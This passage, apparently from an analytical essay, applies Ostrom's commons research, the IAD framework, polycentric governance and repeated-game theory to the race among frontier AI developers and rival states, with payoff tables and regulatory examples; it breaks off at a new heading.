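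Public tolerance is another shared resource. One company's accident could lead voters to demand strict limits on every company, including careful ones. Developers also share the time left for safety research before dangerous capabilities arrive, and any company that speeds up shortens it for the rest. Unlike a fish stock, this time never grows back, so even perfect restraint can only make it last longer.

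The more serious difference is that nobody can measure these things well. In the Raymond Basin, a referee could tell users how much water they could safely pump, but nobody can tell AI developers how many careless releases the world can bear. Without such a figure, each developer can sincerely believe that it is taking no more than its share.

The people harmed would be different too. A herder who helps to ruin a pasture loses his own grazing, but an AI disaster would also harm billions of people who had no part in the race. In *Design Principles for Global Commons* (2011), Paul Stern, a psychologist who had edited *The Drama of the Commons* with Ostrom and others, asked how far Ostrom's principles apply to global resources and to the risks of emerging technologies, where the damage is often a by-product and the people who benefit may not be the people harmed.

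Stern kept much of Ostrom's approach but revised the list. He recommended:

- investing in science, so that people understand the resource and what their use does to it
- setting up independent monitoring that is accountable to everyone with an interest in the resource
- giving the affected parties a real part in making the rules
- connecting institutions at every level from local to global
- planning for institutions to change

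Stern's version of monitoring matters a great deal for AI. Ostrom's monitors were users or answered to them. If the users are AI companies, following her principle literally would let the industry supervise itself, and the companies might agree on a level of risk that suits them but not the public. Stern's version avoids this, but his list has less evidence behind it than Ostrom's because there are few long-lived global institutions to learn from.

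### Small groups and large differences

Ostrom didn't assume that her local results would carry over to the whole planet. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), she and four colleagues listed six further difficulties in managing global resources. The table applies each one to two kinds of AI race.

| Difficulty | Companies in one country | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| More participants make it harder to agree on rules and enforce them | Slight: there are few frontier developers | Slight at first: few states have frontier developers |
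| Cultural differences make shared interests harder to find | Slight | Large |
| Shared resources affect one another | Moderate: AI rules also affect energy use and science | Large: they also affect trade and defence |
| Change is so fast that past lessons stop applying | Large | Large |
| Treaties require every party's consent | None: a legislature can bind a company that objects | Large |
| There is only one planet on which to experiment | Large | Large |

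Most of Ostrom's cases involved small groups, as critics say, but the frontier AI developers are a small group too, with fewer members than any of the Los Angeles basins had water users. If group size were all that mattered, the developers would be in a good position to cooperate.

The local scale of her groups matters more. Their members could usually see what the others were doing, expected to go on living together, and were subject to a state. A court could eventually bind a holdout such as the city of Hawthorne. No such court can bind a government that refuses to sign an AI treaty, and the government can use its refusal to bargain for special terms. The objection is therefore much stronger for states than for companies governed by the same legislature.

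### Whether there is enough time

The fishers of Alanya spent over ten years improving their system for sharing fishing sites, and the West Basin's users took 16 years to go from a lawsuit to a final judgment. AI can change radically in far less time.

Bostrom made a general version of this argument. It takes time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate the details and build an institution to carry it out. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. There may be little time between a danger becoming obvious and the last chance to act on it. That chance could even pass before the danger is obvious, if some people deny the danger or if explaining it publicly would help somebody to cause it.

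Copying can save some of this time. Sustrik noticed that the Central Basin's users could skip steps that had proved unnecessary in the West Basin. They spent about $600 per well owner, compared with about $6,000 per party in the West Basin. Some of the difference may have had other causes, but it makes sense that the second group to solve a problem can do it more cheaply.

AI developers could likewise draft rules, train inspectors and choose an arbitrator before they need them. But they can't copy everything, because many good rules depend on local conditions. At Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, fishers use different rules at two launching sites about a kilometre and a half apart. One site produces the very large catches, while the other is more reliable when fish are scarce. The fishers also have to allow for the weather and the high price of the morning's first catch. Sustrik pointed out that if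 the climate changed, a system like this could stop working even if its rules stayed the same. AI developers would face the same problem if they limited computing power and then learned to build equally dangerous models with less of it.

The speed of AI progress is a strong argument against waiting for institutions to develop by trial and error, but a weaker one for a world authority, because governments would need time to negotiate that too. Bostrom noted that one state could impose a solution faster, but only if it were already powerful enough to overrule all the others.

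### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Trial and error also requires people to survive their errors. In one of Bostrom's two examples from the history of nuclear weapons, American scientists predicted in 1954 that the Castle Bravo bomb would explode with a force of about 6 megatons, and were confident of a figure between 4 and 8. The force was 15 megatons, because they had left out the contribution of one type of lithium. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the scientists could find their mistake and correct it.

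Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the whole atmosphere. Other scientists correctly calculated that it would not. If they had overlooked something as important as the lithium, nobody would have been left to correct them.

Ostrom's institutions tolerate some failure. Even her best laboratory groups, which had chosen their own fines, broke 4 per cent of their agreements. If each of five AI developers had an independent 4 per cent chance of breaking a safety agreement each year, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be 87 per cent.

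| Chance that a breach causes a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% |
| 1 in 2 | 64% |

In the top row, the developers could respond to a first breach with a warning and a small fine, as a Spanish irrigation community would. In the bottom row, they would have to prevent nearly every breach. Japanese villagers in a similar position, who patrolled their dikes every night during a drought, didn't rely on mild penalties. The objection is therefore stronger the more harm one breach can do. Ostrom's evidence about occasional offenders is of very little use for a technology with which one mistake is likely to be fatal.

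A single world authority would not necessarily be safer. Bostrom acknowledged that a harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government, which might then never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. With many separate governments, some can learn from the mistakes of others, but a bad enough mistake about who should rule a single world government could be permanent.

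### Rivals who want each other to lose

Two farmers on the same canal may compete for water, but neither usually gains from the other's bad harvest. Rival states, however, often care about being ahead of each other, and this can destroy the basis for cooperation.

Suppose that, in the assurance game where two developers get 3 each by testing, each developer subtracts a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own. Each cares only about its own payoff when *w* is 0, and only about the difference between the two payoffs when *w* is 1.

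| Outcome for one developer | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It releases, the rival tests | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Both test | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both release | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| It tests, the rival releases | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Pure conflict |

Joint testing is worth 3 − 3*w* to each developer, and releasing alone is worth 2 + 3*w*. Once *w* is greater than one sixth, a developer does better by releasing even if its rival tests, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With even a modest amount of rivalry, then, inspection is not enough without enforcement. When *w* reaches 1, the developers have nothing to agree on, because every gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

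Real rivals are probably somewhere in between. Even hostile governments are unlikely to consider a disaster for both countries as good as safety for both, so *w* should be below 1 for catastrophes. Hostility can also change. At Gal Oya, Sinhalese and Tamil farmers cleared a canal together even though people there still talked about past murders over water. But those farmers could all have more rice, while two states can't both have military superiority over each other, however much goodwill there is between them. This objection therefore stands for states that want such a lead, but it is weaker for companies in a growing market.

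### Outsiders and the Montreal Protocol

AI developers who agree to wait can't exclude outsiders the way the village of Törbel could keep newcomers off its pastures. A company or state outside the agreement can benefit from the safety it produces, or race ahead while the members wait.

Governments faced a similar problem with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A country that went on using them would still benefit from whatever ozone the others saved. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of CFCs. They also agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, first in CFCs and later in products containing them. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these restrictions changed the countries' incentives.

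Suppose ten countries use CFCs. A country that gives them up loses 5 and adds 1 to the payoff of all ten, including its own. If all ten gave them up, each would gain 5, yet each does 4 better by keeping them, whatever the others do. Now suppose that countries that give up CFCs refuse to trade with those that don't, and that a country loses 1 for each trading partner it loses.

| Other countries that have joined | Joining, free trade | Staying out, free trade | Joining, restricted trade | Staying out, restricted trade |
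|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma under free trade, but if members restrict trade with non-members, a country gains by joining once seven of the other nine have joined, and after that no member wants to leave. The restrictions don't help at the beginning, because the first few members would cut themselves off from most of their trading partners. The negotiators therefore agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This let a country sign early without the risk of acting almost alone.

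Alongside the threats, the treaty gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to help them with the cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty. Bostrom counted it as a success, but only in a note that contrasted it with the world's slow response to climate change.

The Protocol shows that states can solve a global collective action problem without a world government. It also shows that an agreement can work even if nobody can be shut out of its main benefit, as long as members control something else that outsiders want. For AI, that might be advanced chips, cloud computing or access to customers.

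CFCs were an easier problem in several ways. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, but no substitute offers a state the advantages it might expect from superintelligence. A country that can make its own chips would also lose less from staying outside an AI treaty. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, but the treaty came 13 years later, and a similar delay could be far too long for AI.

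Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect than cheating on an AI agreement would be. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Air samples would not reveal a secret training run, so an AI agreement would need inspectors or some way of tracking computing power.

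Rival states resemble Ostrom's villages much less than rival companies do. States have no court above them and may care more about their lead than about what they could gain together. Trade restrictions also work only against states that depend on trade with an agreement's members. Companies under one government avoid most of these problems, so Ostrom's evidence is more useful for them, if the public also has a say in the rules. But neither companies nor states can rely on learning from experience if a single breach of the rules could be catastrophic.

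## Institutional analysis and polycentric governance applied to AI

AI companies under one government are better placed to govern themselves than rival states are, but they would still have to decide what their rules should be. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University developed the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework for examining such decisions. McGinnis (2020) explains its terms in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*.

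The basic unit is the action situation, in which people or organisations each choose what to do and the results depend on all their choices. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example with fixed players, choices and payoffs, but people in a real action situation may be able to change any of these. What they do depends on the physical nature of the thing they share, how far they trust and understand one another, and the rules they actually follow, which may differ from the written rules.

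The framework sorts those rules into seven kinds, each of which determines one part of the action situation. McGinnis also lists what happens by default when no such rule exists.

### A speed limit for training runs

Suppose five frontier developers have agreed that, each year, none of them will train a model with more than twice the computing power it used for its largest model the year before. Developer A has enough chips for a run four times as large and must decide whether to start it. The next table shows what each of the seven kinds of rule would be in this case.

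| Kind of rule | What it settles | The rule in this case | If there is no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | There are members, an inspector and three arbitrators | Everyone has the same role |
| Boundary | Who enters and leaves a role | Any frontier developer may join, but must give a year's notice to leave | Everyone stays in that one role |
| Choice | What people in each role may do | A member may start a run within the limit, but needs permission for a larger one | Anyone may do anything physically possible |
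| Aggregation | How separate choices combine | Permission requires the votes of four of the five members | Everyone acts independently |
| Information | Who knows what | Each member keeps its own records of computing use and reports one total a year | Everyone can know the consequences of everyone's actions |
| Payoff | Who gains and who pays | A member that breaks the limit pays a fine of 50 | Everyone keeps whatever they can obtain and defend |
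| Scope | Which outcomes the rules cover | The limit covers training new models but not running existing ones | Any physically possible outcome may result |

McGinnis calls choice rules "authority rules". Without any rules, the five developers would simply be racing. The default assumption about information is too optimistic for AI, since a company can hide a training run.

Now suppose A gets 60 if everyone obeys the limit, and 20 if it obeys while its rivals don't. Breaking the limit brings A another 20 in either case, before any fine. Because A writes its own annual report, a breach has only a 10 per cent chance of coming to light, so the fine costs A 5 on average.

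The members then change only the information rule, requiring data centres to send A's records to the inspector every week. The inspector could be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to the company. The chance of discovery rises to 80 per cent, and the expected fine rises to 40.

| A's choice | Rivals obey | Rivals break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the limit | 60 | 20 |
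| Break it when only A sees the records | 75 | 35 |
| Break it when the inspector sees them | 40 | 0 |

Whatever its rivals do, A does better by breaking the limit under the old information rule and by obeying it under the new one. Obeying becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery passes 40 per cent, because the expected fine then exceeds the 20 that A would gain by breaking the limit. A fine below 20 wouldn't deter A even if discovery were certain.

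If all the members could read the records, they would know who was obeying the rules, but they would also learn how strong their rivals were. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a highly decisive race more dangerous. An inspector who announced only whether each member had obeyed would avoid much of that risk.

Other rules could undo the improvement. If members could leave at a day's notice, A could resign and start its run the next day. The scope rule already leaves a gap, because A could use its spare chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model on AI research.

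A's decision about the run belongs to the framework's operational level, where people act under existing rules. The members set the limit, the fine and the inspector's access at the collective-choice level. Constitutional-level decisions determine who takes part in those collective choices, such as whether governments or the public vote alongside the five companies. A dispute can move between levels. If A fails to get permission for its run, it may campaign for a looser limit or ask a legislature to abolish the agreement.

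The prediction about A comes from the invented payoffs, and the framework alone could not have produced it. McGinnis distinguishes a framework, which lists the factors that might matter, from a theory, which picks out the important ones, and a model, which specifies how they work. IAD is useful mainly as a checklist. Anyone who proposes "monitoring" for AI, for instance, still has to decide who will see which records and what those people can do about a breach.

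### Ostrom's ideas in AI research

Researchers who apply Ostrom's ideas to AI have mostly studied shared resources and communities, and paid little attention to races. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies the ways communities can share data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy, and compares them using Ostrom's eight design principles. Its examples include data cooperatives, whose members control the data they pool, and BigScience, a collaboration that built openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but Garrido-Merchán points out that the effort people put into checking, documenting and hosting it is limited.

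Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses the design principles to examine how a company can keep its employees and AI agents working towards its goals. Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019), in *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, concentrate on the constitutional level. Their three cases are cryptocurrencies, data systems for cannabis, and amateur Minecraft servers. They argue that designers of online communities think hard about how to influence users but neglect who may change the rules.

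That question also applies to the speed limit, but most of this research is about people who want to share something. Rivals who want to restrain one another may instead need to limit what is shared. When a community releases a powerful open-weight model, it succeeds in sharing the model, but no one can then control who uses it.

### Many centres of decision

The five developers in the example had a single agreement, whereas many separate bodies make rules for AI. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren studied a similar arrangement in 1961, when critics were calling American metropolitan areas chaotic for having so many overlapping local governments. The three called these areas polycentric, meaning that they had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent of one another. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (2023) traces the idea back at least to Michael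 Polanyi in 1951 but credits the 1961 article with first applying it to political systems.

In a passage that McGinnis quotes, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote that many centres function as a system to the extent that they take account of one another when they compete, make agreements to cooperate, or use some central means of settling conflicts. Two neighbouring towns with separate fire brigades are merely fragmented if neither knows what the other is doing, but they form a small polycentric system if they agree to help at each other's fires and a court can decide who pays.

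In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) argued that households, cities and states should cut emissions without waiting for a global solution. One of her reasons was that they would benefit directly. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city that burns less fuel has cleaner air. When Berkeley, California, offered to pay for solar panels and energy-saving improvements and let owners repay the cost over 20 years, applicants claimed the program's entire $1.5 million in ten minutes.

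Separate efforts also let people compare policies and drop the ones that fail, while a mistake in a global policy can spread everywhere. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, companies could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. The credits were so valuable that manufacturers produced the gas just to destroy it. Manufacturers and investors received more than €4.7 billion for work that should have cost about €100 million.

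Critics of local action answer that emissions leak. A chemical company that faces strict limits in Europe can move production to a country without them. Other countries can free-ride, and a firm may not develop a cleaner technology if every region has different rules. Ostrom accepted that these problems were real, but thought that an effective and fair global system was unlikely to arrive soon and that emissions would keep growing in the meantime. Since then, the European Union's emissions have fallen considerably while the world's have continued to rise, which gives both sides some support.

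Her argument from local benefits applies only partly to AI. A company that tests its models carefully may get a more reliable product and fewer lawsuits, but one that trains its next model more slowly gets no comparable reward and may lose customers. Independent local efforts are therefore more likely to lead to careful testing than to slow the race.

### Who makes the rules for AI

The next table lists some of the main rule-makers for frontier AI and classifies their rules in IAD terms.

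| Rule-maker | Main rules | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Information, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union | Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Choice and information, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
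| China | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion need a security assessment and registration | Choice |
| AI companies | Their own policies on when a model is safe enough to train or release | Choice, though each company can change its own policy |
| Government evaluators | Tests of models, often with access that developers grant voluntarily | Information |
| UN, OECD and G20 | Scientific advice, principles and discussion | Mostly information |

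SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining the models' developers. China's rules for generative AI services date from 2023.

None of these three laws limits how quickly a developer may train larger models, so developer A would generally be free to start its run. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) finds that most governance efforts worldwide go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Companies also have far more money than the people checking them. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million over two years to what is now the AI Security Institute. An industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

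AI rule-makers respond to one another. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Gulf states and China agreed in May 2025 to develop a joint framework for cooperation on data security.

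But governments can also respond to one another by loosening their rules. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models. The European Union has since moved further from safety towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash. Britain's government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Governments that compete for AI companies can end up in the same kind of trap as the companies.

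In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to stop individual states from regulating AI, but American courts can decide how far federal power over the states extends. No court can settle a dispute about AI between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while the United States currently prefers to shield its industry from regulation. By the 1961 test, AI governance is polycentric inside the United States and the European Union, but between the United States and China it is much closer to fragmentation.

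### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from the history of other international institutions. A central body can prevent conflicts between rules, such as the one the Montreal Protocol created by encouraging countries to replace CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. A single body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to small countries that can't send experts to every meeting.

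Central bodies can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway.

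The risk of capture is harder to assess. A single institution gives lobbyists one target, but a powerful country or company can afford to send representatives to many institutions, while its weaker opponents can't. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design matters more than the number of bodies, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended checking whether existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate, and organise themselves to fill gaps.

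Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the United Nations must lead. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, thinks a distributed system is already taking shape and will be more resilient, because when politics blocks one route, others stay open. The paper draws on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the United Nations, NATO, ASEAN and the African Union. The bodies had similar priorities, such as accountable algorithms, data protection and help for workers, but disagreed about methods. On transparency, for example, ASEAN favours telling people when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally.

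Similar priorities are weak evidence of a working polycentric system. Turobov says the priorities arose because the bodies faced similar problems, without coordinated negotiation, so the similarity doesn't show that the bodies adjust to one another. The spread of the OECD's 2019 principles on AI, which the G20 later endorsed, is better evidence. But a government can support accountable algorithms and still want its companies to win the race. Cihon and colleagues' third question is whether anyone is filling the gaps, and the largest remaining gap is in limits on frontier development.

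*Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, predicted in February 2026 that an AI summit in New Delhi would be too crowded to produce a meaningful international agreement. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people. The paper recommended developing solutions in smaller settings and using large gatherings to scale them up later. The World Trade Organization developed in a similar way out of many regional and sectoral trade treaties, according to Cihon and colleagues, but it took decades.

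Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that rapid global progress is possible until a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on unacceptable risks, prepare ways to shut models down, and set up private channels between rival governments. These are sensible precautions even if no crisis comes. But the plan can lead to global rules only if a crisis is bad enough to change minds and not so bad that nobody can recover from it. The disjointed response to Covid-19, which they treat as a warning, shows that even such a crisis may not produce cooperation.

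### When one careless developer is enough

The most serious objection to relying on many centres of governance is that AI safety may depend on whichever developer takes the least care. With climate change, cuts by half the world's cities reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide below what it would otherwise be, even if the other half do nothing. But if four of five AI developers become extremely careful, the fifth can still cause a catastrophe. Economists call this a weakest-link good. Another example is a sea wall, which protects an island only as well as its lowest section.

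The strength of the objection depends on how the risk is divided. In the next table, each of five developers has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and four of them cut their risk by three quarters under an agreement.

| How the risk is divided | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| All five start at 4% | 18% | 8% |
| Four start at 1% and the fifth, which stays outside, is at 15% | 18% | 16% |
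| All five start at 4%, but the fifth rises to 12% as customers and staff move to it | 18% | 15% |

In the first row, partial cooperation works about as well as it does for emissions. In the second, it achieves little because the four careful developers were not the main source of risk. In the third, which is the equivalent of carbon leakage, the agreement still helps, and it would do net harm only if the fifth developer's risk rose above about 15 per cent.

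Local rules can still be useful despite this objection, but a few good regulators can't make up for a missing one if the most dangerous developer is beyond their reach. As an alternative to a world authority, governments could each enforce the same minimum standard on their own developers and remain free to set stricter rules. This would require the United States and China to agree on the minimum and on some way of checking compliance.

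Governments could also pressure a developer that refuses to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with non-members. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the governments with authority over those companies could allow sales only to developers that meet the standard. This would not affect chips the developer already owns.

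## Repeated dealings between a few developers

The two developers in the first payoff table chose only once, so neither had to worry about how the other would respond. Frontier developers release new models repeatedly and watch what their rivals do. If one company cuts its testing short, the others may do the same next time. Expecting that response can restrain a company even when no regulator can fine it, an effect game theorists call the shadow of the future.

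### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Suppose the developers play the same prisoner's dilemma every period, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each follows a strategy called grim trigger. A developer using this strategy tests until either developer releases early, then releases early in every later period.

Whether this keeps them testing depends on the discount factor, *d*, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Getting 3 in every period is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A developer that releases early gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Testing is at least as good when

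3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the discount factor must be at least (temptation − reward)/(temptation − punishment). With a factor of 0.9, testing is worth 30 and releasing early is worth 14.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a developer can cut its testing for two periods before its rival finds out, it gets a payoff of 5 twice before its payoff drops to 1. The condition for cooperation becomes *d*² ≥ 0.5, so the discount factor must be at least about 0.71. If the breach stays hidden for four periods, the factor must be at least about 0.84.

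Retaliation also requires the race to continue into another period. If each period carries a 50 per cent chance that one developer wins the race for good, and releasing early doesn't affect which one wins, next period's payoff counts for half as much. A discount factor of 0.9 then falls to 0.45, which is too low for joint testing to be stable. The next table combines the two problems for developers whose discount factor would otherwise be 0.9.

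| Chance per period that someone wins for good | Effective discount factor | Longest a breach can stay hidden before cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 6 periods |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3 periods |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2 periods |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1 period |
| 50% | 0.45 | Cheating pays even if the rival responds in the next period |

These figures overstate the case for keeping the agreement if releasing early helps a developer to win, as it probably does. Suppose that nobody can win while both developers test, but that a developer that releases early while its rival is still testing has a chance *q* of gaining a permanent lead worth 10 a period. With a discount factor of 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth 14 + 81*q*, and keeping it is worth 30. Breaking it is therefore the better choice once *q* passes about 20 per cent. If the lead were worth 50 a period, a 4 per cent chance would be enough.

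### Many stable outcomes

Even very patient developers may not cooperate. If each expects the other to always release early, testing gives a payoff of 0 and releasing early gives 1, so permanent racing is stable at any discount factor.

Unequal arrangements can be stable too. A might test every time while B releases early in every fourth period. A then averages 2.25 and B averages 3.5. Both do better than the 1 they would get by racing, so the threat of racing can keep them to the arrangement if they are patient enough. The folk theorem generalises this: sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others do. The theory therefore shows that joint testing is possible, but it doesn't predict whether developers will test or which of them will get the better deal.

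The threat of racing forever can also keep the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* at a safe pace, though racing is stable too when the danger is moderate. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival never does loses about 1.5 per cent of the value of racing. This small loss is enough to stop a profit-maximising firm from slowing down first.

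### The last round and doubts about a rival

If selfish players all know which round is the last, an agreement between them unravels backwards from that round, as in the laboratory pool games. In an AI race, the last round might be the model that makes its owner's lead permanent.

Developers can cooperate more easily if they don't know which round will be the last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with only a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) But another round has to remain reasonably likely. If all the developers expect that after some date the chance of another round will be too low to support restraint, the agreement will unravel backward from that date, as it would from a known last round. Better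 forecasts of when AI will reach a decisive level could therefore make cooperation harder.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that doubt about a rival's character can also delay the unravelling. Suppose B thinks A might be committed to tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With two rounds left, B can test first and then release early. B then gets 3 and then 5 if A plays tit for tat, but 0 and then 1 if A is selfish. If B releases early in both rounds, it gets 5 and then 1 against tit for tat, or 1 and then 1 against a selfish developer. B does better by testing first if it thinks the chance of tit for tat is above one third.

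A selfish A therefore has a reason to hide its selfishness. Say three rounds are left, and B will test in the first two unless A has already shown that it is selfish. A gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 if it releases early in the first round, but 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 if it tests in the first round and releases early in the second.

In a long game, a much smaller doubt is enough. With these payoffs, the theorem of Kreps and colleagues implies that if B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is playing tit for tat, both developers will keep testing until 63 or fewer rounds remain, as long as they don't settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for both. With a 1 per cent chance, the figure is 603 rounds. The true figures may be much lower, because the researchers didn't try to find the tightest bounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any testing in a race with only a dozen major releases left.

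Even if B knows that A is selfish, both will keep cooperating as long as A isn't sure that B knows, since both gain. When Dario Amodei speaks of a "race to the top", rivals may not be able to tell whether he means it or is being strategic, and for a while the answer may not affect how they should respond. It matters near the end, when a selfish developer stops cooperating and the models are at their most powerful.

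In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this reputation model in the laboratory and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

### False alarms

The discussion so far has assumed that every breach eventually comes to light and that nobody is wrongly suspected of one. Members of a cartel, however, often can't see how much the others are selling. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that see only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. When the price drops below a trigger level, the firms fight a price war for a set time and then cooperate again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and all the firms know this, but they still have to carry out the price wars because cheating would be profitable without them.

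AI developers could face the same problem. A rival's model may improve suddenly because the rival skipped its tests or because its researchers had a good idea. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a real breach always raises an alarm, and a false alarm has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in any period when both developers test.

| Response to an alarm | Is it enough to deter cheating? | Average payoff per period |
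|---|---|---|
| Race for one period | No | – |
| Race for two periods | Yes | 2.71 |
| Race forever | Yes | 2.05 |

Forgiving suspected breaches quickly avoids a lot of racing, but forgiving them too quickly invites cheating. Even with the two-period response, the developers spend about a sixth of their time racing over breaches that never happened. If the alarm catches only half of real breaches, each punishment has to last five periods, and they race a third of the time. If it catches fewer than about 31 per cent, even the threat of racing forever won't deter cheating.

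A cartel that punishes cheating with a price war loses money, but its customers benefit. If AI developers punish cheating by releasing untested models for a while, they create the danger their agreement was supposed to prevent. They would be better off with a different penalty, such as cutting the offender off from shared safety tools.

Restraint is harder to sustain when there are more rivals. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that as the number of firms grows, the best output they can sustain approaches the level they would choose without cooperating. Larger random changes in demand also tend to weaken their restraint.

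### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known evidence on repeated play comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, had the highest average score among the 14 entries in the first tournament. It won again in the second, which had 63 programs and didn't tell entrants how long the games would last. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was simple, never defected first, retaliated promptly and resumed cooperating once the other program did.

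Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code working and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat, the original winner, won 63 per cent of the reruns. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which could break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent.

The field also suited tit for tat, because many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1 per cent chance of coming out wrong, tit for tat fell below tenth place. It also finished outside the top 16 among 272 programs, most of them newer. An entry that relied on teamwork between programs won an anniversary tournament in 2004, according to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020).

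A more important limit for an AI race is that tit for tat never outscores its opponent in any single game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won the tournaments by scoring fairly well against nearly everyone. That would suit a company that wants steady profits, but it doesn't help one that cares only about finishing first.

### How people play

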